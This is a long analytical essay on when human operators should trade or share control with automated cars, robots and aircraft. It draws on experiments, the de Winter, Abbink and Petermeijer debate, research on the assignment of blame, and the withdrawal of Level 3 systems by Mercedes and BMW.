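Studies of other robots often compare a new form of control with a simpler one, such as full manual control, instead of comparing traded with shared control. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019), for example, tested traded control for disaster response. Operators who could switch between driving a robot by joystick and letting it navigate alone did better than operators who always drove it themselves. In a simulated version, performance improved again when the software could also switch modes. Operators had a lower workload and did better on a second task, mentally rotating three-dimensional objects.

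These results support letting operators use automation when they have other work to do. They are not a reason to prefer traded control over shared control, because a shared controller might also have outperformed the joystick.

Traded control can also lead to conflicts when the operator and the software can both take control, because each may keep taking it back. Chiou's software measured performance by whether the robot was moving towards its goal as fast as it should. An operator who slowed down to inspect something could therefore be rated as driving badly, and the software might take over.

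Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022) tried to prevent this in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*. Their software uses a webcam to detect whether the operator is facing the screen, and estimates where the operator is trying to go. It does not hand control to someone who is looking away, and it lets an operator explore without interruption.

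Thirteen people drove a simulated robot through a disaster site with each version. Average collisions per run fell from 1.23 to 0.23, and ten people had no collisions, up from five. The paper reports a p-value of 0.23 for the reduction, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.023. Completion time did not change significantly. A badly designed switch may therefore account for part of traded control's disadvantage in a comparison. The webcam rule would also suit released control, where the robot should check whether anyone is looking before it gives up control. The robot would still need a fallback in case the operator did not look back in time.

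The evidence for blending is also one-sided. *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control* (Owan, Garbini and Devasia, 2015) tested a robot arm putting a peg into a hole that was not exactly where the robot expected it. The software gave the operator more influence as the peg approached the surface, where an error in the hole's position mattered most. The blended system could tolerate an error more than five times as large as the robot could when working alone.

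The operator could see the real hole through a camera, while the robot relied on the hole's expected position, so the improvement may have come mainly from adding a person who could see. In a traded version, the arm could carry the peg close to the surface, stop, and let the operator insert it. A fair experiment would use the same arm, camera and position errors for both versions and measure how much of the operator's time each takes. A similar experiment with powered wheelchairs could use one path planner that either steers the chair through a doorway alone or blends its commands with the user's. Since an arm or a wheelchair can usually stop safely before handing over, traded control should do better in these tests than in a car about to enter a bend.

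## The arguments over when traded control is acceptable

Experiments can show which form of control leads to fewer collisions in a given test, but they can't determine how much risk is acceptable or who should be responsible for it. De Winter and colleagues debated these questions in front of students for about ten years and published the debate in 2022. Abbink argued for shared control, De Winter argued for traded control, and Petermeijer tried to work out when each is appropriate. They discussed only cars, and only shared control through forces on the steering wheel and pedals. Much of the traded control they discuss requires the driver to monitor the automation, so some of their arguments change when the driver is allowed to stop watching.

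### Abbink: whoever is responsible should share control

Abbink's argument has four premises:

1. In open traffic, automation will keep meeting situations that it can't handle, so a human has to correct it.
2. People who have given up control often correct it too late.
3. People who share control stay involved and can correct it sooner.
4. People who remain responsible for a car should have the form of control that best lets them correct it.

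He concludes that drivers should share control for as long as they are responsible. He attributes the pitfalls of automation to the decision to trade control, since the same software could instead apply force to the steering wheel while the driver holds it.

Abbink argues that automation still needs people. He points out that the major developers of "driverless" cars had to stop operating during the COVID-19 outbreak because they had no access to their test drivers, and that airliners still carry two pilots even though an aeroplane took off, flew and landed automatically in 1947. De Winter replies that companies such as Waymo already deploy vehicles without a steering wheel. Both can be right, because a car that drives itself in one part of a city may be unable to do so elsewhere. But released control doesn't require a machine that works everywhere. A car that can drive itself only on motorways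 may let its driver read there, provided that it detects in good time that it is about to reach the limits of its abilities. Abbink's first premise therefore counts against release only where the machine can't detect an approaching limit.

Whether drivers take back control too late depends on how much warning they get, and Abbink says that researchers typically discuss 10 to 30 seconds. Even if cars could give that much warning, he expects drivers to lose skill and to adapt their behaviour in unhelpful ways. These are weaker objections to traded control than late takeovers, because there is little direct evidence that automation erodes skill, and drivers also adapt to haptic guidance, a form of shared control, by driving faster.

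The earlier experiment with a silent failure before a bend supports the third premise. But a test of one failure can't settle Petermeijer's doubt about whether drivers keep paying attention to the road after long use.

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people assign responsibility for accidents with automation, warns that shared control between humans and robots complicates accountability, in her abstract in University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*. If a driver and a motor push the wheel in opposite directions and the car hits a post, a recorder can store both torques, but it can't show where the driver would have steered without the motor. Sharing control may give a driver who bears responsibility a better chance of preventing the crash, but also make it harder to settle who was at fault.

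### De Winter: hand over wherever the machine is better

De Winter reasons from the number of people who die on the roads:

1. Human errors and violations cause most serious road accidents.
2. Keeping people in the control loop keeps their errors in it.
3. Serious failures of the automation are rare, and engineers can remove the causes as they find them.

He concludes that there is a moral duty to hand driving over to machines where this is feasible.

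Some researchers consider driving remarkably safe because fatal accidents per kilometre are so rare. De Winter answers that an American's lifetime chance of dying in a car accident is 1 in 101. Petermeijer accepts that people make fatal errors but considers it a fallacy to use those errors as an argument for automation. The law makes drivers responsible for controlling their cars, so nobody can blame an accident on a car that worked as designed. The statistics therefore don't show how many accidents a machine would have avoided or how many new ones it would have caused. Suppose human error causes 90 of 100 crashes. A machine that avoids 80 of those 90 but causes 30 new crashes reduces the total to 50. If it causes 90 new crashes, the total rises to 110.

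De Winter's second premise draws on a 1995 paper in which Sheridan argued that people in the loop may respond slowly and unreliably. This is why operators of high-speed trains and nuclear plants have to keep their hands off the controls in critical situations. The emergency-steering experiment, in which drivers turned some correct manoeuvres into collisions, is consistent with Sheridan's argument.

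Abbink wants to leave automatic emergency braking and steering out of the debate, because emergency braking acts only at the last moment, for example when a collision is less than 0.8 seconds away, and no driver speeds towards an obstacle relying on the brakes. De Winter calls this a debating trick to get rid of an inconvenient counterexample. Abbink is right about released control, because emergency braking never requires a driver who has been reading to take back control. But De Winter's example does show that a machine should act by itself when a person has no time to. Toshiyuki Inagaki put this more exactly in a 1999 model, which Parasuraman and Byrne describe in a chapter excerpted by Taylor & Francis. In his model, the machine should control the task if a person can't respond effectively in the time an emergency leaves, as when an engine fails late in a take-off run. A released driver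 who gets two seconds' warning of a stationary lorry is in much the same position.

The two sides also interpret the accident record differently. Abbink cites almost 400 crashes involving automated driving technologies that carmakers reported in the United States between July 2021 and May 2022. De Winter replies that serious crashes are rare and have other causes too, such as a truck driver who failed to give way or a crash barrier in poor condition. Neither gives a crash rate, and researchers would need the distance driven in each way on similar roads to compare automated with manual driving.

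De Winter is probably right that investigation removes faults over time, but somebody usually has to encounter a fault before engineers can remove it. People may not accept that risk even if total deaths fall. Petermeijer cites a survey indicating that the public would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were considerably safer than human drivers.

Events since 2022 lend some support to each side. The speed limit for automated lane keeping has risen to 130 km/h, which fits De Winter's expectation that the operating domain will grow. The forecast that Mercedes will drop Drive Pilot fits Abbink's observation that few manufacturers commit to Level 3, although the forecasters attribute the expected withdrawal partly to cost and weak demand. The 70% reduction in torque conflict from better tuning weakens De Winter's complaint that shared control annoys drivers.

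### Petermeijer: it depends on the environment

Petermeijer thinks that the other two disagree largely because they picture different roads. De Winter imagines places where automation already drives well, or soon will. Abbink imagines places where it will struggle for years. Petermeijer's own argument runs:

1. Drivers take over well when they get plenty of time and badly when they don't.
2. In simple environments a machine can see its limits coming, while in complex ones nobody knows the time budget in advance.
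3. A driver who shares control can correct an error as it happens.

He therefore prefers traded control in structured environments with proper safeguards, such as a vehicle that can bring itself to safety. He prefers shared control where the environment is more complex or the machine's limits are poorly defined.

De Winter and colleagues sketch hypothetical curves of how traded, shared and manual control perform as the environment becomes more complex. Traded control performs best in simple environments and then gets worse. Shared control stays useful over a wider range, but even it has to be switched off in the most complex places, such as city centres with mixed traffic. Manual control peaks at moderate complexity, because drivers get drowsy on empty motorways and overloaded in dense city traffic. As technology improves, the curve for traded control should extend into more complex environments.

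Testing the hypothesis requires a way to measure complexity. A warehouse full of moving shelves looks complicated but may be simple for a robot that receives every shelf's position. An empty motorway in fog looks simple, but a camera may fail there. Petermeijer partly acknowledges this when he treats a simple environment and a capable machine as interchangeable. A more useful measure might be the share of problems that the machine signals early enough for a slow operator to respond. With the invented harm rates in the earlier break-even calculation, release was safer than sharing once this share passed 98.5%. By that threshold, release would be safer for a warehouse robot at 99% but not for a street robot at 80%, however busy either place looked.

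The irony that better automation can make a failure worse, which Wickens and colleagues (2020) call the "lumberjack hypothesis", also applies in simple environments. Petermeijer would have to reply that the safeguards limit the danger, because a driver who has relaxed completely does less harm if the vehicle can reach safety alone.

His advice for towns, where time budgets are unknown, is less convincing. He would accept either shared control or traded control with the driver's hands near the wheel at all times. The second option is monitored traded control, and a hands-on rule did not help the Volvo test-track drivers. Keeping the hands close also shortens only one part of the driver's response.

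### What the two sides agree on

Abbink concedes that traded control is the best solution once automation is reliable enough for carmakers to take responsibility while it is active. De Winter wants to hand over control only where the machine does better. Both consider a fully autonomous car a desirable goal. They now disagree mostly about how soon machines will be good enough on which roads, and what drivers should do until then.

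Abbink's test gives manufacturers a reason to be honest about reliability, because they have to pay for crashes. But accepting responsibility shows only that a manufacturer can afford the crashes. If a system causes one serious crash a year for every 10,000 cars, and each crash costs the manufacturer 1 million euros, the company could cover the cost by adding 100 euros a year to each car's subscription, even if human drivers would have crashed less often. A manufacturer might also refuse responsibility for a system that is safer than human drivers, because a single court case could be ruinous. The test is therefore a useful requirement, but regulators still need evidence about the crashes themselves.

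### When high automation is justified

The most influential general framework predates the debate. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers it as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. In the version Elish summarises, it has ten levels of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that makes every decision without human input. A designer first considers how a given level would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill. Secondary criteria include the automation's reliability and what its decisions and actions put at risk. Petermeijer concludes from this that high automation is justified when the effects on the operator are small, the machine is reliable, and its decisions put little at risk.

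Petermeijer explains why emergency braking meets the condition about harm, although a literal reading would forbid it because lives depend on it. When a crash is about to happen, braking hard does little harm, while not braking guarantees a bad outcome. The relevant measure is therefore the harm from a wrong action compared with the harm from the alternatives. A fallback reduces that harm for released control. If a delivery robot misjudges a kerb and can stop on the pavement, the mistake delays it by a few minutes. A car that can't stop safely has no such protection, even if it makes mistakes less often.

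Human-factors researchers disagree about how much such frameworks help. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question whether they have predictive value and whether they are useful for designing highly automated systems. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that refining the model can answer some of the concerns about its use in design. For released control, the framework is more useful as a checklist than as a way to calculate a decision, because it doesn't specify how to weigh, say, a 1% gain in reliability against a month without practice.

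### Blame for a task that nobody could have done

The argument from responsibility concerns fairness more than the number of crashes:

1. People deserve blame for an outcome only to the extent that they had a fair chance to prevent it.
2. A released operator has no fair chance to prevent harm from a silent failure, or from a request that comes too late.
3. Released operators therefore don't deserve the blame for such harm, and whoever gave control to the machine should answer for it.

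The same reasoning applies to many operators who have to monitor a system but can't sustain their attention. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) describes turning active controllers into passive monitors as a problematic design choice, especially when society still holds them responsible for the result.

According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the design framework in *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) includes the related principle that responsibility should match a person's ability and authority to control. The same summary describes a 2025 study in which Suryana and colleagues applied ideas about meaningful human control to interviews with 103 Tesla users. The study identified gaps between what users expected and what the car did, and cases where users followed the rules inconsistently.

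Public opinion doesn't follow this principle. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, gave 250 people one of five stories about a crash. In every story, a car that had driven itself for a long time suddenly asked the driver to take over, and the driver failed. The driver had been paying attention, choosing a podcast, reading the news, or daydreaming for a short or long time. Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less aware of the situation and less able to avoid the crash, but their view of the driver's ability had no significant effect on how much they blamed the driver. They blamed a daydreamer about as much as a driver who had chosen to read, and didn't shift the blame to the manufacturer when the driver was less able to act. In the statistical model, the manufacturer's responsibility rating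 was about 56 points lower than the driver's on a 100-point scale.

These drivers were supposed to supervise, so people might judge a driver released from that duty more kindly. But Beckers and colleagues also cite studies in which people shifted blame to the vehicle or its maker when the driver could not override it. A released driver still has a steering wheel, so the public may still blame them. Abbink co-wrote both this study and *Meaningful human control*, so neither independently supports his side.

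*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how an operator with limited control can absorb the blame for a whole system, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. One case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that the automatic system had started. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error.

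De Winter could cite the same accident, since a journalist who covered it said the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone. Both readings are correct, because the operators made the accident worse and the control room gave them little chance to know better. For the designer of a released robot, the case is a warning against calling someone back and then showing them misleading information.

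A harder objection is that people may have a duty to watch if watching saves lives. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* considers cars that reduce accidents by 15%, where a duty to intervene would reduce deaths by another 15%. That benefit would seem to oblige users to stay alert, even though they could no longer nap on the way home. The duty covers only dangers that a driver could reasonably foresee and react to in time. This argument rules out releasing people from watching if they would still catch many of the machine's failures, because convenience is a poor reason to give up those lives. But the duty achieves little beyond providing someone to blame if people would catch hardly any failures.

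### Conditions for releasing the operator

These arguments and the evidence on take-overs suggest seven conditions for released traded control. The table shows what happens when one condition is missing and the other six hold.

| Condition | If only this one is missing |
|---|---|
| The machine foresees its limits | It sends no request, and nobody is watching |
| The time margin is sufficient even for slow operators | Most people cope, and the slow ones depend on the fallback |
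| The fallback works | An operator who doesn't respond may crash |
| The operator is reachable | Every request ends in the fallback, so the robot may be safe but stuck |
| The hand-back is clear | Human and machine may each believe that the other has control |
| The operator keeps their skill | They take over in time and then steer badly |
| Responsibility follows control | The operator takes the blame for failures they couldn't prevent |

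Nobody in the debate lists all seven conditions. Petermeijer supplies the first three in substance, although he speaks of long time budgets and doesn't single out the slowest operators. The emphasis on the slowest operators comes from the distribution of response times. The responsibility condition combines Abbink's concession with the framework for meaningful human control. The United Nations' lane-keeping regulation already requires a reachable driver and a clear hand-back in cars, but extending these requirements to every released robot is an inference. Making maintained skill a condition is also an inference, because the debaters treat loss of skill as a pitfall but don't set a minimum.

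Some of the conditions matter more than others. A good fallback can make up for a slow or absent operator, but not for limits that the machine doesn't predict. It also can't help once an unskilled operator has taken over, because it only protects against a missing response.

Suppose that a fleet makes 100,000 take-over requests. Operators respond in time to 99,000 of them, and the fallback handles the rest. If one fallback in 1,000 ends in a crash, and one take-over in 1,000 does because the operator is out of practice, there will be one crash after a fallback and 99 after take-overs. The better the fallback, the more a designer should worry about the operators who do respond. Refresher training would help, and so would asking less of them, such as only choosing a route for a stationary robot, which doesn't require them to be good at steering it.

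An unclear hand-back can also undo a successful response. If a driver rests a hand on the wheel and the car registers this as consent and stops steering, nobody may be in control. At 130 km/h, the car travels 72 metres in two seconds.

Removing the condition about responsibility would affect safety gradually, because a manufacturer that can blame operators has less reason to pay for better sensors or a better fallback. Fairness to the operator would justify the condition even if that effect were small.

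### Whether the two forms can be combined

De Winter and colleagues consider a car with haptic lane-keeping for ordinary driving and automated steering for emergencies. The driver would share control almost all the time, and the machine would take over when a person had no time to act. Two problems need more research. A wheel that turns suddenly could hurt someone gripping it, and the software needs a rule for *arbitration*, deciding whose command prevails when driver and machine disagree. De Winter and colleagues also mention *manoeuvre-based control*, in which the driver orders a manoeuvre such as a lane change and the machine carries it out, and Flemisch and colleagues' (2014) framework for "cooperative control", which covers both trading and sharing.

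Another combination is to release the driver on the motorway and share the steering in town. The car could also share control during the handover itself, as in the experiment by van Dintel and colleagues. This combination would fit Petermeijer's hypothesis, and the driver would steer every day instead of a few times a year. But it would also add modes, which create more chances of a mode error, so the change from released to shared control needs as clear a hand-back as any other.

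Designers who combine traded and shared control must still choose between them for any given moment, because nobody can read an email and steer at the same time. But they can decide separately for each stretch of road or stage of a task whether the operator may look away. For example, a hospital robot could travel an empty corridor at night without its operator's attention, then share control with a nurse who guides it by hand between occupied beds.

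## How traded control has fared in cars, aircraft and remotely supervised robots

Until their makers withdrew the option in 2026, a few German luxury cars let the driver stop watching the road. Airline pilots have traded control with autopilots for decades, but their job is to keep monitoring. Driverless taxis usually slow down or stop before calling remote staff, who were not watching until then. Surgical robots carry out some steps alone while a surgeon stands by.

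| Case | Who has control before the call | Time to respond | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes-off car | The car | About 10 seconds | The car stops with its hazard lights on |
| Airliner in cruise | The autopilot, monitored by pilots | Often minutes, sometimes seconds | The other pilot takes over |
| Driverless taxi | The car, even while a remote worker advises it | Often no fixed limit once it has stopped | The car stays where it is or pulls over |
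| Surgical robot doing one step alone | The robot, monitored by a surgeon | Seconds | The tool stops, if stopping is safe |

### How the eyes-off cars worked

According to Mercedes-Benz (2021), Drive Pilot became in December 2021 the first Level 3 system approved under UN Regulation No. 157, the lane-keeping rules described earlier. German buyers could order it from May 2022, for 5,000 euros before tax on the S-Class (Self Drive News, *A system for conditionally automated driving can be ordered for S-Class*, 2022). It worked in dense motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h.

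A software update later raised the limit to 95 km/h. Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024) says that, under certain conditions, the car could then drive itself in flowing traffic anywhere on Germany's 13,191 km of motorway. The driver could watch a film, read a newspaper or work. The car had two sets of steering, braking and electrical systems, and more than 35 sensors of several kinds.

The driver had 10 seconds to answer a take-over request, according to Good Morning America. If the driver did not respond to increasingly urgent prompts, the car braked to a controlled stop with its hazard lights on. A car that holds 95 km/h for 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² travels about 350 metres before stopping, compared with about 200 metres at an initial speed of 60 km/h.

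Mercedes told Autonomous Vehicle International that its car had to brake by itself in an emergency, because drivers who are allowed to disengage cannot be expected to notice an urgent danger and take over immediately. The 10-second takeover period was for problems the car could detect in advance, such as the end of the approved road.

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 reached customers in March 2024, only in Germany and in the 7 Series. It cost 6,000 euros and worked at up to 60 km/h on motorways with a barrier between the carriageways, according to BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*. It could work in the dark, which BMW claimed as a first. It did not work in roadworks, at toll plazas, in rain, or in wintry conditions below 3°C (BMWBLOG, *BMW Explains Why It’s Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech*, 2026). Like the Mercedes, it stopped if the driver did not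 respond.

BMW also won approval to combine Level 2 and Level 3 in one car. A Level 3 driver must be ready to resume control "within a few seconds", according to BMW Group's *Road to autonomous driving*. BMW's Level 2 motorway system worked at up to 130 km/h and required the driver to watch the road throughout. Drivers could rest their hands in their lap in either mode, but could read only in Level 3. To prevent mode errors, BMW relied on display symbols, sounds and a camera that checked the driver's attention.

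In the United States, California DMV (2023) made Mercedes the first company allowed to sell or lease cars with an automated driving system to the public. The American version worked only on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that owners paid for the hardware and then $2,500 a year.

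### Why the carmakers withdrew them

Mercedes dropped Drive Pilot, as forecast. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that the updated S-Class and EQS arrived without it, and that the company cited lukewarm demand and high production costs. BMW removed Personal Pilot L3 when it updated the 7 Series in spring 2026. Its head of development, Joachim Post, said that "demand for this was not at a stage where we could be profitable", as BMWBLOG reports. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that in November BMW was still citing weak demand while continuing development.

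A rough calculation shows why few people bought it. A commuter who spends 20 minutes a day, 200 days a year, in motorway traffic slow enough for the system could use it for about 67 hours a year. Spread over four years, the 6,000-euro price is 1,500 euros a year, or about 22 euros per hour of reading. If rain, cold and roadworks rule out half of those hours, the price doubles to about 45 euros per hour. BMW's new Level 2 system costs 1,450 euros on the iX3 and works in far more places, but the driver can't read while using it.

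Level 3 systems are also expensive to develop. A McKinsey survey cited by Reuters put the cost of a motorway Level 3 system at up to $1.5 billion, roughly double that of a Level 2 system that also works on city streets. Stellantis, whose brands include Peugeot and Jeep, shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025 because of cost, technical difficulty and doubts about demand.

The computer in Mercedes's Drive Pilot had reached its limit and could not manage even 100 km/h, according to auto motor und sport's *Keine Level-3-Autonomie mehr*. Mercedes had also ended its contract with Luminar, its supplier of *lidar*, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Jacobs reports that Luminar failed to meet the terms and later declared bankruptcy.

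Liability adds to the cost. The manufacturer is responsible while the car is driving, so it has to do much more testing and documentation, as auto motor und sport's *BMW streicht Level 3 im 7er zur Modellpflege* explains. S&P Global also treats the manufacturer as liable at Level 3, but the Reuters report quotes a law journal article that calls the division of responsibility in the United States murky. The hardest cases are probably crashes just after a take-over request, when a court would have to decide whether the driver had enough time to take over.

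Reports conflict on what Mercedes will do next. Its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, said the company had been "too early", and Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* concludes that it will skip Level 3 and aim for Level 4 after 2030. Auto.cz points out that Mercedes has repeatedly said it is not giving up Level 3 and is developing a 130 km/h version, with no announced date. Auto.cz's account draws on more of the company's statements and is probably more reliable.

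### Commercial failure and safety

The stated reasons for withdrawing Drive Pilot and Personal Pilot L3 do not include a crash. Both systems failed as products, but this does not show that their handovers failed. S&P Global writes that such systems "work technically but are commercially unsustainable".

The withdrawal does not prove that they were safe either. If human drivers on similar roads caused two deaths per billion kilometres, a system would have to cover about 1.5 billion kilometres without a death to show that it does no worse, by the reasoning used earlier for rare take-over failures. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 2,000 kilometres a year with the system on, would take 75 years to cover that distance.

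Other events would provide useful data much sooner. Regulation 157 requires cars to record take-over requests and minimal-risk manoeuvres, so manufacturers could publish how often drivers respond late and how often the car has to stop by itself. A few thousand requests would be enough to show whether one driver in 100 or one in 1,000 misses the 10-second limit.

Crashes of Level 2 cars are not evidence about ordinary customers in released control, because Level 2 drivers had a duty to watch. The almost 400 American crashes that Abbink cites were too early to include any such customers, since they all happened at least a year before California let Mercedes sell Drive Pilot. The fatal Uber crash is not evidence either, because the backup driver was supposed to be monitoring.

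Critics of Level 3 mostly object that the handover is difficult. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor quoted in the Reuters report, says that the car has to detect that it needs a human, give warning, and keep driving for at least 6 seconds and probably much longer. At 130 km/h, a car travels 217 metres in 6 seconds. He would prefer a Level 4 car with a useful operating domain. Daniel Sperling of the University of California, Davis, told Good Morning America that "a lot can happen in 10 seconds". Both objections are weaker against a car that can brake for obstacles and stop by itself, as these cars were designed to do, than against one that depends on the driver during those seconds.

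The narrow operating domain that put buyers off also made the handover easier. At the same braking force, a car stops from 60 km/h in less than a quarter of the distance it needs from 130 km/h. A stationary car is also less of a hazard in dense, slow traffic. A system that appeals to more buyers will have to work at higher speeds and in worse weather, so a good record in traffic jams would not be enough to justify it.

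The withdrawal may even reduce safety. Both companies now offer Level 2 systems that cover more roads but require constant attention, which people are bad at sustaining. BMW's camera checks whether the driver is looking at the road, and the iX3 will not set off from a traffic light if they aren't. But as the Volvo test-track drivers showed, someone can be looking at an obstacle and still wait for the car to respond.

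### The next eyes-off cars

China first approved cars with Level 3 capability in December 2025, according to TimesLIVE. It cleared a Changan saloon for congested roads in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and an Arcfox for certain expressways in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. Volkswagen plans to put Level 3 in customers' cars in China in the second half of 2027, according to Carscoops' *Volkswagen’s Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See*.

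S&P Global reports that China prohibits hands-free driving even at Level 3. Keeping their hands on the wheel saves drivers only the time it takes to return them there when taking over. It also makes using a laptop awkward, which removes part of the benefit of not having to drive.

Ford plans an eyes-off system for affordable electric cars from 2028. General Motors (GM) plans to start the same year with the Cadillac Escalade IQ, an expensive electric SUV, and then extend the system to its best-selling pickups. *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026) reports that the test cars have duplicate steering, braking and power supplies, and that GM's test fleet has covered more than five million miles on American roads in eight months. GM already has a million cars with Super Cruise, its hands-free Level 2 system (Observer, *Mary Barra Pushes GM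 into A.I. and Autonomous Driving*, 2026), so it has many customers to sell the new system to.

GM's product chief, Sterling Anderson, rejects the Level 3 label. "We are not developing L3 autonomy," he said in October 2026. He distinguishes systems that need a human ready to take over from systems that don't, and wants GM to skip the first kind. The car's response when the driver doesn't take over matters more than the label. Reports from 2025 said that a person would still have to drive on exit ramps. If the driver is asleep as the exit approaches, a car that can drive the motorway could pass the exit and continue to a safe stopping place. The handover would then be a convenience. If the car had to stop in a live lane instead, it would depend on the driver much as a Level 3 car does.

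GM has also tested hundreds of volunteers in a simulator that surrounds a real car with screens, while instruments recorded their eye movements, heart stress and sweating, according to the Associated Press' *From ‘Hands-Free’ to ‘Eyes-Off’* (2026). These tests can identify confusing signals before anyone is at risk, though they have the same limits as other simulator studies.

### Why trading control works in aviation

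Airliners fly on autopilot for most of a journey, and flying is very safe. In the debate published by de Winter and colleagues, Abbink explains why this is a poor precedent for cars. Airlines select their pilots, train them extensively and put two in each cockpit. The pilots follow strict procedures and checklists, get help from air traffic controllers, and usually have far more time to respond than a driver does. Ordinary drivers have none of these advantages, and they share the road with pedestrians and cyclists.

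De Winter points out that engineers remove faults as incidents come to light, which may be another reason automated flight is safe. If this is what makes it safe, carmakers can do the same without turning drivers into professionals. American regulators already collect reports of crashes and of occasions when test cars switch out of automated driving.

The Boeing 747 pilots in the earlier experiment missed callouts despite their training, which also suggests that training alone is not enough. Training may help people respond to something they have noticed more than it helps them keep watch.

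Pilots sometimes have little time too. When a collision-avoidance system tells them to climb or descend, they should begin within about 5 seconds. They can usually manage this because they are awake, in their seats and practised in one specific response. A driver who has been reading has a similar amount of time, but lacks that preparation and must choose among several possible responses.

The second pilot is the easiest part of the explanation to put into numbers. Aviation doctors have long used a rule of thumb for sudden illness. A pilot with a 1% chance of incapacitation in a year has roughly a one-in-a-million chance in any given hour. About a tenth of a typical flight is critical, such as take-off and landing. Simulator tests suggested that the other pilot fails to save the aircraft in about one in 100 incapacitations at those moments. The expected accident rate is therefore

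1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = one in a billion flying hours

On an airliner, the other pilot is an effective human fallback because they are already following the flight. Airline practice is therefore good evidence for traded control that is monitored and has a trained backup, but little evidence for letting a lone operator stop monitoring.

### Letting one pilot rest

Manufacturers and airlines have proposed an arrangement much closer to released control. During cruise on long flights, one pilot would stay at the controls while the other slept, so two pilots could do a job that now takes three or four. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this *extended minimum-crew operations* and commissioned research on it from a consortium led by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre.

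The resting pilot would be out of the loop, and might have to take over because the other pilot had collapsed, dozed off or met a problem too big for one person. EASA published the results in 2025 and concluded that, with present cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that the arrangement would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

The research identified several problems:

- The aircraft would have to detect that the pilot on duty was incapacitated or asleep.
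- A pilot who has just woken thinks slowly for a while, an effect called *sleep inertia*.
- Nobody would check the actions of the pilot on duty.
- The pilot on duty would sometimes need to leave for the toilet.

Sleep inertia alone makes the time a pilot needs to take over far longer than in any driving experiment. Existing European guidance lets a pilot nap in the cockpit while a colleague flies, but recommends about 20 minutes of recovery before the napping pilot takes control. An autopilot can easily cover those 20 minutes in steady cruise, but a fire or a loss of cabin pressure may leave less time.

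Suppose the pilot on duty has a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing in any hour. To keep accidents from this cause to one in a billion hours, detecting the collapse, waking the colleague and getting them safely in control could fail only once in 1,000 times. The limit could be looser if the autopilot can keep flying, since a late response would then usually do no harm. But that margin disappears if the same cause, such as smoke in the cockpit, both incapacitates the pilot and creates the emergency.

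Air France Flight 447 shows how little a returning pilot may be able to do. In June 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain had left to rest about eight minutes earlier, and two co-pilots were at the controls. According to the final report of the BEA, the French accident investigators, the captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection, while the aircraft was in a *stall* (its wings no longer produced enough lift). It hit the sea less than three minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

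The captain was awake and highly experienced, and he returned quickly, but he found confusing instruments, a stall warning that kept stopping and starting, and two colleagues who could not tell him what was happening. The crash shows that arriving in time is not enough if the operator cannot work out the robot's state, although it isn't a direct test of released control because two qualified pilots were already flying.

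Better automation could change EASA's answer. Garmin's Autoland, certified for small aircraft in 2020, can choose an airport, radio air traffic control and land if the pilot stops responding. It was first used in a real emergency in December 2025, when it landed a twin-engined aircraft in Colorado after a loss of cabin pressure. Airliners can also land automatically, but their pilots have to set up the approach. An airliner that could do all of this alone would have a fallback if its pilot did not wake up.

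### Driverless taxis and delivery robots

A remote worker can help a vehicle in two ways. In *remote driving*, the worker steers and brakes over a video link. In *remote assistance*, the worker answers a question or suggests a path while the vehicle keeps driving itself. Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, uses remote assistance. In 2024 it said that its cars can send "fleet response" staff a question, such as which lanes are closed, and that a car does not have to follow their advice.

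In remote assistance, therefore, the car hands a decision to a remote worker but keeps control of the steering and brakes. This removes the hardest part of a take-over, which is stabilising a moving vehicle. The worker still has to understand the scene, but a stopped car can usually wait.

Waymo told US Senator Ed Markey in a February 2026 letter that about 70 assistance workers, some of them in the Philippines, were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. It put the typical one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A car at 40 km/h travels 1.7 metres in 150 milliseconds and 2.8 metres in 250. Such delays matter a great deal for remote steering but hardly at all when a worker is telling a stationary car which lane is closed.

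These numbers work out to about 43 cars per worker. If all the cars were in service and the workers took no breaks, each car could get help at most 2.3% of the time on average. Cruise, GM's former taxi subsidiary, said in 2023 that its cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time. At 4%, one worker could serve no more than 25 cars.

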